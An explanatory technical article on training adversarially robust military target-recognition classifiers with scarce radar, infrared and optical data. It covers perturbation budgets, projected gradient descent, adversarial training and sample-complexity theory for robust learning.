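# Training adversarially robust military target recognition on scarce data

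## Target recognition, adversarial examples and two kinds of accuracy

Automatic target recognition (ATR) uses software to find and identify objects such as tanks, ships and aircraft in sensor images. *Fifty Years of SAR Automatic Target Recognition* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2025) splits the task into detection, which locates possible targets in a large scene, and classification, which assigns each one to a category. Between the two steps, the software cuts out a small image, called a chip, around each possible target.

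A target classifier receives a chip as a grid of brightness values, scores every vehicle class in its training data, and picks the class with the highest score. A standard classifier with ten classes will pick one of the ten even when the vehicle belongs to none of them. Nearly all current classifiers are neural networks, which learn from labelled examples. Researchers have known for more than a decade that small, deliberate changes to an image can make such a network give a wrong answer. Training can make networks less vulnerable to these changes, but this kind of training usually takes more labelled images than ordinary training, and military datasets tend to be small.

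### Radar, infrared and optical chips

Most public work on the problem uses synthetic aperture radar (SAR). Camus, Monteux and colleagues explain in *Fast Generation of Representative Synthetic Dataset with Salsa to Train ATR Models* (2026) that a moving antenna on an aircraft or satellite sends out a series of microwave pulses, and a processor combines the echoes into one image. SAR works at night and in any weather, and man-made metal structures dominate the echoes. Each pixel records an echo's strength (magnitude) and its phase, which carries timing information. *Towards a Large Language-Vision Question Answering Model for MSTAR Automatic Target Recognition* (2026) describes the common simplification of discarding the phase and keeping the magnitude as a greyscale image.

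That picture resembles a poor photograph but has different properties. Interference between echoes gives it a grainy texture called speckle. Tall parts of an object can appear shifted towards the radar (layover), and the object casts a radar shadow. Much of a vehicle's signature comes from a few bright points where its surfaces reflect energy back to the radar. Zhou and colleagues note that even a small change in azimuth (the compass direction of view) or depression angle (how steeply the radar looks down) can alter which points dominate. Two chips of the same tank may therefore differ more than chips of two different tanks.

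An infrared chip records heat. *Multiple View Generation and Classification of Mid-wave Infrared Images using Deep Learning* (2020) describes a US Army collection filmed from 900 to 5,000 metres away, in which the vehicles are grey, unevenly warm and very small against the background. Optical chips carry colour and fine detail but depend on daylight. *Automatic Target Recognition on Synthetic Aperture Radar Imagery* (2020) rates optical images as sensitive to illumination, and infrared and radar images as insensitive to it. It rates all three as sensitive to the target's pose, so a training set for any of these sensors has to show each vehicle from many sides.

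### Why labelled images are scarce

Pose alone makes collection expensive. One image per degree of azimuth at four depression angles comes to 1,440 images for a single vehicle in one configuration on one patch of ground. Camus and colleagues point out that turrets also turn, doors open, crews fit and remove fuel tanks, the ground changes the echo, and every radar has its own frequency and noise. They consider it infeasible to measure all the combinations. Labeling the radar images also takes expertise. Liu, Li and colleagues (2025) spent nearly two years producing the 194,324 radar images of 40 vehicle types in *ATRNet-STAR*. They also found that more than half of radar target-recognition studies still relied on MSTAR, a dataset that US government laboratories recorded in the mid-1990s.

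Secrecy keeps much of the existing data from researchers. Fokkinga, van Woerden and colleagues (2026), in *Class-specific diffusion models improve military object detection in a low-data domain*, cite restricted access to operational imagery and built their own optical dataset from 959 web photographs of 15 vehicle classes. According to *A Comprehensive Survey on Synthetic Infrared Image synthesis* (2024), the US Army infrared collection is open only to researchers in NATO countries.

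Radar images of foreign equipment are even harder to collect, because an army cannot put an adversary's newest vehicle on a test range and fly a radar around it. According to Booz Allen's *Automating Radar Target Recognition with Simulated Data*, the US Defense Department has few radar images, if any, of newer enemy systems. Booz Allen is a consultancy that develops simulated radar images for the Air Force, so it has an interest in making this claim, but Camus and colleagues, who work with the French defence procurement agency, also warn that measured images of the target of interest may not exist.

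The war in Ukraine has produced an exception to the shortage of data, an annotated set of 5 million battlefield frames described in the Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Ukrainian defense companies to train their own AI models*. Antoniuk (2026), in *Ukraine to give Britain access to battlefield data to train AI*, reports that the data come from cameras and infrared sensors and show targets including tanks, artillery and air defence systems. Britain became the first foreign partner with access in August 2026. Up to 12 British companies may train models on the data (Mukhina, 2026, *Ukraine is opening access to 5 million frames of real combat*), but the data stay inside the Ukrainian system. For camera and infrared data, the shortage is therefore partly a lack of access. A large frame count can also overstate how varied a dataset is, because neighbouring video frames are nearly identical. Majumder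 (2024), in *Adversarial ML Radar Literature*, argues that more samples are not always better and that samples should cover the angles, noise and clutter a classifier will meet.

### Perturbations and budgets

Write a chip as a vector $x$ of $d$ pixel values, each scaled to lie between 0 and 1. A chip of 128 × 128 pixels, the usual size in radar work, has $d = 16{,}384$. Let $y$ be the true class and $f(x)$ the class that the classifier returns. An adversarial perturbation is a vector $\delta$ that an adversary chooses so that $f(x+\delta) \neq y$. Without some limit the exercise would be pointless, since the adversary could replace the tank with a picture of a truck. The limit is the perturbation budget $\varepsilon$:

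$$\|\delta\| \le \varepsilon$$

The double bars stand for a norm, a measure of size. Two norms are common:

$$\|\delta\|_\infty = \max_j |\delta_j|, \qquad \|\delta\|_2 = \sqrt{\textstyle\sum_j \delta_j^2}$$

Under the $\ell_\infty$ norm, the adversary may change every pixel by up to $\varepsilon$. The usual choice for images is $\varepsilon = 8/255$, about 3% of the brightness range. The $\ell_2$ norm limits the overall size of the change across all pixels. Changing every pixel of a 128 × 128 chip by 8/255 gives an $\ell_2$ size of about 4. With an $\ell_2$ budget of 4, an adversary could make that same faint change everywhere, or could turn 16 pixels from black to white and leave the others alone. A robustness figure therefore means little without the norm and budget used to measure it.

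The adversary's knowledge also matters. In a white-box attack, the adversary has full access to the tested model's weights and uses them to compute the perturbation. An adversary using a transfer attack computes the perturbation on another model and hopes it also works on the tested one. White-box attacks are stronger, so they are a stricter test.

Radar classifiers with no defence do badly under adversarial attack. *SRAW-Attack* (2026) covers eight networks trained on MSTAR, all with strong accuracy on unaltered chips. A standard white-box attack succeeded about 73% of the time on average, and at least 60% of the time on each network.

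### Clean accuracy and robust accuracy

Results like these call for two separate scores. Take $m$ test images $x_i$ with labels $y_i$, and let $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ equal 1 when the statement in the brackets is true and 0 otherwise. Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered images that the classifier gets right:

$$A_{\text{clean}} = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} \mathbf{1}\left[f(x_i) = y_i\right]$$

Robust accuracy is the share that it gets right under every perturbation within the budget:

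$$A_{\text{rob}}(\varepsilon) = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} \min_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon} \mathbf{1}\left[f(x_i+\delta) = y_i\right]$$

Robust accuracy counts an image as misclassified if even one perturbation within the budget causes an error. Since $\delta = 0$ is always within the budget, robust accuracy cannot exceed clean accuracy. It also cannot rise as $\varepsilon$ grows.

Nobody can try every $\delta$ in 16,384 dimensions, so a tester runs an attack and counts the images the classifier still labels correctly. A better attack might have caused it to mislabel some of those. The published number is therefore an upper bound on the classifier's robust accuracy on those test images, and a weak attack makes the bound loose.

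### Projected gradient descent and adversarial training

The standard attack for this purpose is projected gradient descent (PGD). Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made it the common yardstick. It relies on the loss $L(\theta, x, y)$, a number that is large when a network with weights $\theta$ gives a poor answer for image $x$ with label $y$. One step looks like this:

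$$x^{t+1} = \Pi\left(x^{t} + \alpha\,\operatorname{sgn}\left(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^{t}, y)\right)\right)$$

The gradient $\nabla_x L$ gives, for each pixel, the direction of change that would raise the loss. The method keeps only the sign of that direction and moves every pixel up or down by a small fixed amount $\alpha$. If a pixel is now further than $\varepsilon$ from its original value, the projection $\Pi$ moves it back to that limit. The method then computes the gradient at the new image and repeats. With $\varepsilon = 8/255$ and $\alpha = 2/255$, a pixel that always moves the same way reaches its limit after four steps, and later steps correct pixels for which the direction that raises the loss has changed.

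PGD can get stuck at a perturbation that is worse than those near it but not the worst overall. Mądry and colleagues restarted it from 100,000 random points around each of several images and found that the final losses clustered tightly, with no extreme outliers. They took this as evidence that no other method using gradients alone would do much better, but acknowledged that isolated perturbations might still be worse.

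Adversarial training puts the attack inside the training loop. Ordinary training looks for weights that make the average loss small on the images as they are. Adversarial training looks for weights that make it small on the worst version of each image:

$$\min_{\theta}\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\left[\max_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\right]$$

Here $\mathcal{D}$ is the distribution of images and labels that the classifier will meet, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over it. PGD approximately solves the adversary's problem, the inner maximum. The trainer works on the outer minimum by updating the weights using the perturbed images. Old perturbations become less effective as the weights change, so the trainer has to compute new ones at every update. With ten PGD steps, each update takes roughly eleven forward and backward passes through the network, compared with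 one in ordinary training.

In *ARMOR*, Wickramasinghe, Ye and colleagues (2026) adversarially trained three networks on 2,747 MSTAR radar chips with ten PGD steps per update, then attacked them with twenty, at $\varepsilon = 8/255$ in the $\ell_\infty$ norm. Clean accuracy was between 92% and 98%, and robust accuracy between 75% and 84%. (*SRAW-Attack* divides MSTAR into training and test images differently, so its 73% is not a "before" figure for these networks.) On FUSAR-Ship, a set of satellite radar images of ships from which they drew 500 training chips, the same three networks reached only 45% to 55% clean accuracy and 39% to 42% robust accuracy. The comparison cannot show how much of this difference is due to the smaller training set, because the ships are also a different problem with badly unbalanced classes.

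### Generalisation gap and sample complexity

The formula for adversarial training contains an average over $\mathcal{D}$, which no one has, so a trainer minimises the average over $n$ labelled images instead. The generalisation gap is the difference between a classifier's accuracy on its training images and its accuracy on new ones. Clean accuracy and robust accuracy each have their own gap.

The two can differ enormously. Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, adversarially trained a network on CIFAR-10, a benchmark of small colour photographs with 50,000 training images in ten classes. The network fitted its training images almost perfectly even under attack. On new images its clean accuracy was about 87%, and its robust accuracy was 47%, some 50 points below the training figure. The network had the capacity to be robust on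 the images it trained on, and most of that robustness did not carry over to others. (The gap can also widen as training goes on, which researchers call robust overfitting.)

Sample complexity turns this into a question about numbers of images. Let $f_S$ be the classifier that a training method produces from a random training set $S$ of $n$ images, and let $\operatorname{err}$ be its error rate on new images. The sample complexity for a target error $\beta$ and a small failure probability $\gamma$ is

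$$n(\beta,\gamma) = \min\left\{\, n : \Pr_{S}\left[\operatorname{err}(f_S) \le \beta\right] \ge 1-\gamma \,\right\}$$

The formula gives the number of images needed for ordinary recognition when it uses clean error, and the number needed for robust recognition when it uses robust error. The robust number is at least as large, because an unaltered image that the classifier gets wrong also counts as a robust error. It is infinite if the budget is large enough for an adversary to turn a typical chip of one vehicle into a typical chip of another.

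### What the pixel budget leaves out

An adversary who adds 8/255 to chosen pixels needs access to the image file or the data stream that carries it. An intruder in a ground station or data link could have that access, but an enemy crew in a field can change only the scene. Lemeire, Law and colleagues (2025), in *SAIPAS*, distinguish between these digital and physical attacks. A physical adversary might put up camouflage or place radar-reflecting objects near the vehicle. How these changes appear in the image depends on the physics of the sensor and on the viewing angle, which the adversary may not know.

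Lemeire and colleagues point out that limiting a perturbation's norm does not make it consistent with the physics of radar imaging, so the budget admits patterns that no object on the ground could cause. It also excludes changes that an object could easily cause, such as a bright reflection that pushes a few pixels far beyond 8/255. High robust accuracy within the budget therefore does not guarantee robustness to these physical changes. Field evidence cannot settle how much this matters, because Lemeire and colleagues knew of no physically demonstrated attack on a SAR system, only evaluations in simulation.

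The choice of 8/255 is also weakly justified for radar. Wickramasinghe and colleagues adopt it as a widely used limit for changes that people would not notice in an image. But people already find radar images hard to read, as Lemeire and colleagues observe, so an attacker has less need to be subtle. The number's physical meaning also depends on how the engineer converted echo strength to brightness. On a linear scale, a change of 8/255 may overwhelm the weak signal in a radar shadow but barely alter a bright reflection, while on a logarithmic scale it changes the strength of both by the same factor.

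Researchers still use the pixel budget mainly because it is exact, so two laboratories can apply the same test and compare results. It is also relevant to more than sabotage. Schmidt and colleagues' theoretical argument that robust training needs extra data requires only one fixed perturbation per class, so it applies equally to an unlucky shift in conditions that nobody tailored to the classifier. A pixel-budget score is best read as a stress test of the classifier, and its relevance to a real battlefield has yet to be shown.

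MSTAR has about 275 training chips per class, the ship subset has 100, and the web photograph set of Fokkinga and colleagues has 24. Anyone training or evaluating a classifier at this scale needs to know what robust accuracy is achievable with tens to hundreds of images per class, and how to tell whether the classifier has reached it.

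## Why robust accuracy needs more examples: a worked model with two classes

Sample complexity depends on the distribution that the images come from, and nobody knows that distribution for real radar chips. Schmidt and colleagues therefore invented a distribution simple enough that we can calculate by hand how many training chips clean accuracy and robust accuracy each need. Their model leaves out most of what makes target recognition hard in practice, but it shows why robust accuracy needs more chips.

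### The Gaussian model

There are two equally common classes, say tanks with label $y=+1$ and trucks with label $y=-1$. A chip with $d$ pixels comes from

$$x \sim \mathcal{N}(y\theta,\ \sigma^2 I), \qquad \|\theta\|_2 = \sqrt{d}$$

The vector $\theta$ is the average tank chip and $-\theta$ is the average truck chip. Each pixel of an actual chip differs from its class average by independent bell-curve noise with standard deviation $\sigma$. The vector $\theta$ has length $\sqrt{d}$, so a typical entry has size 1 and $\sigma$ alone determines how hard the classes are to tell apart.

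Pixel values in this model are centred on zero and have no fixed range, so a budget of $\varepsilon = 0.5$ is not comparable to the 8/255 used for real images. It is more useful to compare $\varepsilon$ with the entries of $\theta$. If they are all $+1$ or $-1$, an adversary with $\varepsilon = 1$ can shift the two class averages onto each other, and no amount of training data will help.

A learner (any procedure that turns labelled chips into a classifier) may know everything about the model except $\theta$. The obvious way to estimate $\theta$ is to flip the sign of every truck chip and average the lot:

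$$w = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} y_i x_i = \theta + \frac{\sigma}{\sqrt{n}}\,g$$

Here $g$ is a vector of standard Gaussian noise. The classifier multiplies each pixel of a new chip $x$ by the matching weight in $w$, adds the products to get a score $\langle w, x\rangle$, and labels the chip "tank" if the score is positive.

### Why one chip can be enough for clean accuracy

The score of a new tank chip has mean $\langle w,\theta\rangle$ and standard deviation $\sigma\|w\|_2$. The clean error is therefore $\Phi\left(-\langle w,\theta\rangle / (\sigma\|w\|_2)\right)$, where $\Phi(t)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below $t$. By symmetry, the same formula holds for trucks.

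Suppose the learner has a single chip and $\sigma$ is well above 1. The noise in $w$ is as likely to raise the score as to lower it, so $\langle w,\theta\rangle$ stays close to $d$. The length $\|w\|_2$ comes mostly from noise and is about $\sigma\sqrt{d}$. The ratio inside $\Phi$ is therefore roughly $\sqrt{d}/\sigma^2$, which stays large as long as $\sigma$ grows no faster than $d^{1/4}$. Schmidt and colleagues prove that, for some constant $c$, if $\sigma \le c\,d^{1/4}$, one labelled chip gives a clean error of at most 1% with high probability.

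This is possible even though the learner knows very little about any individual pixel. A 64 × 64 chip has $d = 4096$. If the entries of $\theta$ are $\pm 1$ and $\sigma = 4$, about 40% of the weights have the wrong sign after one training chip. The clean error is still only about 0.005%, because a small surplus of correct signs across 4,096 pixels adds up to a reliable score.

### What the adversary gains from a noisy estimate

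An adversary who knows $w$ can attack a tank chip by lowering every pixel that has a positive weight and raising every pixel that has a negative one, each by the full $\varepsilon$. Pixel $j$ then contributes $\varepsilon|w_j|$ less to the score, and the total loss is $\varepsilon\|w\|_1$, where $\|w\|_1$ is the sum of the absolute weights. The robust error follows:

$$\text{robust error} = \Phi\left(-\,\frac{\langle w,\theta\rangle - \varepsilon\|w\|_1}{\sigma\|w\|_2}\right)$$

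*Sharp Statistical Guarantees for Adversarially Robust Gaussian Classification* (Dan, Wei and Ravikumar, 2020) uses this formula, which is exact for any classifier that takes the sign of a weighted sum. The formula does not rely on an attack algorithm, so the usual worry that a better attack would find more errors does not apply.

These are the figures for the 64 × 64 example with $\varepsilon = 0.5$. The mean score before the attack, $\langle w,\theta\rangle$, is about 4,096 in every row.

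| Training chips | Average size of a weight | Score lost to the attack | Clean error | Robust error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.29 | 6,740 | 0.005% | 99% |
| 2 | 2.40 | 4,908 | below 0.00001% | 85% |
| 4 | 1.79 | 3,668 | below 0.00001% | 23% |
| 8 | 1.40 | 2,866 | below 0.00001% | 0.3% |
| Unlimited | 1.00 | 2,048 | below 0.00001% | below 0.00001% |

The second column explains the last one. The entries of $\theta$ all have size 1, but after one chip each weight is $\pm 1$ plus noise of standard deviation 4, and its average size is 3.29. Most of that noise cancels in the clean score, but none of it cancels under attack, because the adversary picks the direction of change separately for every pixel and gains from a large weight whether the weight reflects $\theta$ or chance. Estimation noise therefore increases $\|w\|_1$ but barely changes $\langle w,\theta\rangle$. With one chip, the attack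 removes more than the whole mean score, and the classifier does worse than one that always answers "tank", whose robust error is 50%.

More chips reduce the noise. It takes seven to bring the robust error below 1%, compared with one for the clean error. A smaller budget $\varepsilon$ greatly reduces the number needed. At $\varepsilon = 0.25$ three chips are enough, and at $\varepsilon = 0.1$ one chip gives a robust error of about 0.5%.

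In this example, near-perfect clean accuracy is no evidence that the training set is large enough for robust accuracy. With two chips, the clean error was already negligible, but the adversary could still cause an error on 85% of images.

### How the extra need grows

A rough calculation shows what sets the number of chips. While noise dominates the weights, their average size is about $\sigma\sqrt{2/(\pi n)}$. The attack stops removing the whole mean score once $\varepsilon$ times that size falls below 1, which happens at

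$$n \approx \frac{2}{\pi}\,\varepsilon^2\sigma^2$$

For the example this comes to 2.5 chips, and the exact crossing is just above 3. The number of chips needed therefore scales with the square of the budget $\varepsilon$ and the square of the noise $\sigma$. If $\sigma$ is as large as it can be while one chip is still enough for clean learning, $\sigma^2$ is proportional to $\sqrt{d}$, and the number of chips needed is proportional to $\varepsilon^2\sqrt{d}$.

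Schmidt and colleagues prove the matching theorem. When $\sigma \le c_1 d^{1/4}$, the averaging classifier has a robust error of at most 1% with high probability if

$$n \ \ge\ \begin{cases} 1 & \text{for } \varepsilon \le \tfrac14 d^{-1/4} \\[2pt] c_2\,\varepsilon^2\sqrt{d} & \text{for } \tfrac14 d^{-1/4} \le \varepsilon \le \tfrac14 \end{cases}$$

The first line covers budgets so small that robustness requires no extra data. In the second, the number of chips needed rises with the square root of the number of pixels, although one chip is still enough for clean accuracy. The proof uses constants chosen for convenience, $c_1 = 1/32$ and $c_2 = 64$. At $d = 4096$, these would limit $\sigma$ to 0.25, so the worked example falls outside the theorem's conditions and uses the direct formula instead.

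The direct formula also shows this growth. If $\varepsilon$ stays at 0.5 and $\sigma$ rises in proportion to $d^{1/4}$, one chip still gives a clean error below 0.01%, but reaching 1% robust error takes 7 chips for a 64 × 64 image, 11 for 128 × 128 and about 60 for 1,024 × 1,024. If $\sigma$ instead stayed at 4, going from 64 × 64 to 128 × 128 would reduce the need from 7 chips to 5, since each new pixel carries some signal. The need grows when a larger image lets the learner tolerate more noise per pixel, because the adversary exploits the noise in each pixel separately.

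### Why no learner can avoid it

So far this could all be a defect of averaging. A cleverer method, or a large neural network, might extract a robust classifier from the same few chips. Schmidt and colleagues rule this out below a certain number of chips. Suppose the entries of $\theta$ are themselves random draws from a standard bell curve and $\sigma = c_1 d^{1/4}$. Then for any learner whatsoever the expected robust error is at least $\tfrac12(1 - 1/d)$, practically a coin toss, whenever

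$$n \ \le\ c_2\,\frac{\varepsilon^2\sqrt{d}}{\log d}$$

(The constants differ from those in the previous theorem, and the logarithm is natural.) The proof has five steps.

1. Work out what the training chips reveal about $\theta$. Let $\bar z$ be the average of the sign-flipped chips. By Bayes' rule, $\theta$ given the data follows a bell curve centred on
$$\mu' = \frac{n}{\sigma^2+n}\,\bar z$$
with variance $\sigma^2/(\sigma^2+n)$ in each pixel. The centre is the ordinary average pulled towards zero, and with few chips and much noise it is pulled nearly all the way.

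2. Predict the next chip. Given the data, a new tank chip follows a bell curve centred on $\mu'$ and a new truck chip one centred on $-\mu'$. Both have the same spread. As far as anyone holding only the training data can tell, the position of the centre is the sole difference between the classes.

3. Let the adversary remove that difference. If no entry of $\mu'$ is larger than $\varepsilon$, subtracting $\mu'$ from every tank chip and adding it to every truck chip is within the budget. Both classes now follow the same bell curve, centred on zero.

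4. Count the errors. Any classifier divides the possible images into those it calls tanks and those it calls trucks. Since shifted tanks and shifted trucks have the same distribution, the share of tanks it gets wrong and the share of trucks it gets wrong must add up to 1. The average error is one half.

5. Find how often step 3 works. Across random draws of $\theta$ and of the training chips, the entries of $\mu'$ behave like standard bell-curve draws multiplied by $\sqrt{n/(\sigma^2+n)}$. Write $M$ for the largest absolute value among $d$ independent standard draws. Step 3 works whenever $M$ is small enough, so the expected robust error is at least
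$$\frac12\,\Pr\left[\,M \le \varepsilon\sqrt{1+\sigma^2/n}\,\right]$$
The value of $M$ stays below $2\sqrt{2\log d}$ with probability at least $1 - 1/d$. Step 3 therefore works almost always if $n \le \varepsilon^2\sigma^2/(8\log d)$, and substituting $\sigma^2 = c_1^2\sqrt{d}$ gives the theorem.

The argument uses the learner's method only at step 4, and assumes only that it divides the images into two groups. So the argument applies to networks of any size with unlimited computing time. It also applies to a learner who knows $\sigma$, $\varepsilon$ and the exact shift the adversary will use, because the training data doesn't contain the information needed to separate the shifted classes.

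The theorem averages over $\theta$. It shows that any learner must fail on many possible pairs of classes, but a learner may still succeed on a particular pair that it happens to suit.

### How many chips the best learner needs

The lower bound is too small to be useful in the worked example. With $\varepsilon = 0.5$, $\sigma = 4$ and $d = 4096$, the expression $\varepsilon^2\sigma^2/(8\log d)$ equals 0.06 of a chip. Even if $\sigma$ grew in proportion to $d^{1/4}$, the bound would not reach one chip until the image had nearly 4 million pixels. The bound is weak because step 3 requires the adversary to erase the difference in every pixel at once, so the argument fails if even one entry of $\mu'$ is above $\varepsilon$. The logarithm appears because the largest of thousands of entries is several times the typical one.

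Bhagoji, Cullina and Mittal (2019), in *Lower Bounds on Adversarial Robustness from Optimal Transport*, close this gap by counting partial erasure too. In any pixel where $|\mu'_j| \le \varepsilon$, the adversary removes the difference completely. Elsewhere a difference of $|\mu'_j| - \varepsilon$ survives. The lowest robust error open to any learner after seeing the data is then

$$\Phi\left(-\frac{1}{\sigma}\sqrt{\sum_{j=1}^{d}\max\left(|\mu'_j|-\varepsilon,\,0\right)^2}\right)$$

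With the example's values and $\theta$ drawn from a bell curve, this gives about 35% after one chip, 13% after two, 3% after three and 0.8% after four. The derivation ignores the learner's remaining uncertainty about $\theta$, which would raise these figures by less than one percentage point. With this $\theta$, the averaging classifier's robust error is almost the same as in the table, 99% after one chip and 22% after four.

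So reaching 1% error takes one chip for clean accuracy, four for robust accuracy with the best possible learner, and seven for robust accuracy with plain averaging. Some of the extra chips in the table are therefore needed only because of plain averaging. The rest are unavoidable for any learner that has no information about $\theta$ beyond what the model assumes.

The best learner does better than averaging because it ignores most of the image. After one training chip, only about 160 of the 4,096 entries of $\mu'$ exceed $\varepsilon$. The learner gives the remaining pixels a weight of zero, so the adversary gains nothing by changing them. Averaging keeps all 4,096 weights, so the adversary gains by changing any pixel.

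Even with unlimited data, averaging may not give the best robust accuracy. It converges to $\theta$, the best weights for clean accuracy. Dan and colleagues point out that the best weights for robust accuracy are generally different: each entry of $\theta$ moves towards zero by $\varepsilon$, and entries with magnitude below $\varepsilon$ become zero. When all entries of $\theta$ are $\pm 1$, the two sets of weights are proportional, so averaging with unlimited data loses no robust accuracy.

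One of their test cases has 50 pixels, noise of standard deviation 1 and an adversary's budget of 0.1. The first entry of the class average is 1.1 and the other 49 are 0.1, just small enough for the adversary to erase. The robust error of averaging levels off at about 20%, while the best classifier reaches 16%. More data cannot remove the difference, because averaging estimates the class average itself and the best classifier uses a shrunken version of it. Dan and colleagues propose an estimator that applies the shrinkage to the sample average, accounting for the estimated noise covariance. Its error above the optimum falls to zero in proportion to $d/n$.

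### What carries over to real chips

The example counts in this model do not carry over to real chips, so eight chips per class should not be expected to make a tank classifier robust. The model treats each chip as one fixed template plus independent noise in each pixel, but turning a real vehicle by a few degrees moves its bright points, and there are usually more than two classes. The lesson is that robust accuracy can take several times as many examples as clean accuracy on the same classes, and that the multiple can grow with the size of the image. The multiple of seven is specific to the chosen values of $\sigma$, $\varepsilon$ and $d$.

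Schmidt and colleagues also picked conditions in which the contrast is stark, since one chip is enough for clean accuracy. Carmon, Raghunathan and colleagues (2019), in *Unlabeled Data Improves Adversarial Robustness*, restate the result for clean tasks of any difficulty. They set $\sigma^2 = \sqrt{n_0 d}$, so that about $n_0$ labelled chips give a clean error of at most one third. The number sufficient for a robust error of at most 0.1% is then

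$$n_0 \cdot 4\varepsilon^2\sqrt{\frac{d}{n_0}}$$

and no learner gets meaningfully below 50% robust error with fewer than about $n_0\,\varepsilon^2\sqrt{d/n_0}/(8\log d)$. Leaving constants and the logarithm aside, the multiple is $\varepsilon^2\sqrt{d/n_0}$. For a 128 × 128 chip and $\varepsilon = 0.5$, it is 32 when clean learning takes one chip and 3.2 when clean learning takes a hundred. The proportional penalty is therefore smaller on tasks that are already data-hungry, though the absolute number of extra chips still rises. (In this model the extra chips need no labels, as Carmon and colleagues also prove.)

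Schmidt and colleagues give two reasons why real images might need less extra data than the lower bound suggests. The noise could be much smaller relative to the differences between classes, in which case $\varepsilon^2\sigma^2$ is small and robustness needs little extra data. Or the learner could start with correct information about the classes. Image networks already have some built in, since their convolutional layers apply the same small filters across the whole image instead of learning each pixel's weight separately. Changing the distribution can matter just as much. In their second model, which has two-valued pixels, a simple non-linear classifier needs no extra data. In their experiments on photographs and digits, robust accuracy did need more training images than clean accuracy, but we cannot use the model to calculate how many more a particular set of vehicle chips would need.

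## When the extra need for data grows, shrinks or disappears

In the Gaussian model, a pixel can take any value, so its value doesn't show whether it has been shifted slightly. Schmidt and colleagues also analysed images whose pixels take only two values, where the extra need for data can disappear, depending on the type of classifier.

### Two-valued pixels

Each pixel is now either −1 (black) or +1 (white). The tank template $\theta$ is a fixed pattern of these values, and the truck template is its negative. Each pixel of a chip matches its class template with probability $\tfrac12+\tau$. If $\tau$ is at least a constant times $d^{-1/4}$, one training chip is enough for 1% clean error, as in the Gaussian model.

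In a 64 × 64 chip with $\tau = 1/8$, each pixel matches its template 62.5% of the time. After one training chip, the averaging classifier has a clean error of about 0.002%. An adversary who can change each pixel by 8/255 of the brightness range can reduce the mean score to zero, which raises the error to about 50%. A second training chip brings the error below 1%, but if the adversary can change each pixel by a tenth of the range, reaching that error takes about 35 chips. Other linear classifiers, which also take the sign of a weighted sum, have the same problem. Schmidt and colleagues prove that the number of chips linear classifiers require grows at least as fast as $\varepsilon^2 d/\log d$, and that above $\varepsilon = 3\tau$ no linear classifier has a small robust error.

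Adding one non-linear step to the classifier removes the extra need for data. Before computing the score, the classifier replaces every pixel with +1 if it is zero or more and with −1 if it is below zero. Every original pixel is either +1 or −1, so a change smaller than 1, which is half the brightness range, cannot flip its sign. The step therefore recovers the original chip exactly, and one training chip is enough for 1% robust error against any change below that limit.

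Schmidt and colleagues found that fixed thresholding filters in a network's first layer greatly reduced the number of training images it needed for robust accuracy on MNIST, a benchmark of handwritten digits that are nearly black and white. The same filters made no significant difference on CIFAR-10, a set of colour photographs in which many pixels have intermediate values.

They did not test radar images, so the figures here come from a rough calculation. It assumes that the background speckle follows a Rayleigh distribution, a standard model for radar magnitude, with a mean brightness of 0.2. With a threshold at the median, about 23% of background pixels lie within 8/255 of it, and an adversary can flip all of them. With a threshold of 0.6, the share falls to about 0.1%. A high threshold could therefore protect a map of the vehicle's brightest points, but it would discard the radar shadow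 and all the weaker structure. The bright points also vary in strength, so some would be close to any threshold.

### Guarantees that hold for every distribution

Both models assume a particular distribution. We can instead ask how many chips are enough for any distribution, but this has a useful answer only if we limit the classifiers we consider. The usual measure of a class of classifiers is its VC dimension $v$, the largest number of images that its members can label in all $2^v$ possible ways. For linear classifiers on $d$ pixels, $v = d+1$. If some member of the class makes no errors, ordinary learning to an error of $\beta$ takes roughly $v/\beta$ chips, and picking a member that fits the training chips is nearly optimal.

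The robust version of that method can fail however many training chips it has. *VC Classes are Adversarially Robustly Learnable, but Only Improperly* (Montasser, Hanneke and Srebro, 2019) shows this with an example. Suppose there are many tank images whose allowed perturbations do not overlap. Every classifier in the class labels the unaltered images correctly, but most have blind spots, meaning perturbed tank images that they label as trucks. No two classifiers share a blind spot, which keeps the VC dimension at 1. A learner can check for blind spots only around its training chips, so it cannot tell which classifier also has none around the other images. For any number of training chips, there is a class of this kind in which a learner that must return a member of the class has a robust error above 1/8 with probability at least 1/7, even though some member has no robust error.

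A learner can avoid this problem by returning a classifier from outside the class, which theorists call improper learning. In this example a majority vote of any three members is enough, because at most one of them can be wrong about any image. Montasser and colleagues proved that improper learning works for every class of finite VC dimension and every set of perturbations, but their bound on the number of chips could be exponential in $v$.

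Two proofs from 2026 removed the exponential. Montasser (2026), in *Bagging Robustly Learns VC Classes with Linear Sample Complexity*, and Hanneke and Shaeiri (2026), in *Adversarially Robust PAC Learning with Optimal VC Rates*, show that a robust error of at most $\beta$, with probability $1-\gamma$, takes

$$n = O\left(\frac{v + \log(1/\gamma)}{\beta}\right)$$

chips if some member of the class has no robust error. If none does, Hanneke and Shaeiri prove that replacing $\beta$ with $\beta^2$ in the denominator gives enough chips to come within $\beta$ of the best member. Apart from constants, these are the rates for ordinary learning.

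The method keeps each training chip with probability one half and finds the member with the fewest robust errors on the chips kept. It then takes a majority vote of the members found this way over all possible subsets. Let $q$ be the number of chips that the vote would get wrong if they were missing from the training set. For each of these chips, the proof fixes one perturbed version that the vote gets wrong.

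1. At least half of the runs that omit a given chip are wrong about its perturbed version. It follows that at least 1/16 of all runs are wrong about $q/5$ or more of these images.
2. The VC dimension limits the number of different error patterns on $q$ images to about $(eq/v)^v$. Some pattern with at least $q/5$ errors must therefore come from a sizeable share of the subsets.
3. A run that includes a chip is never wrong about it. Every subset behind that pattern must omit the same $q/5$ chips, and only a share $2^{-q/5}$ of subsets does so.

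The second and third steps are compatible only if $q \le 60v$, so the expected robust error is at most about $60v/n$.

This is consistent with the Gaussian results, because the new theorems compare the worst distribution for robust learning with the worst distribution for clean learning, which already needs on the order of $v$ chips. For a linear classifier on a 64 × 64 chip, $v$ is 4,097. The Gaussian example is easy by this standard, since it needed one chip for clean accuracy and seven for robust accuracy. Robustness can multiply the number of chips an easy case needs without exceeding the number needed in the worst case.

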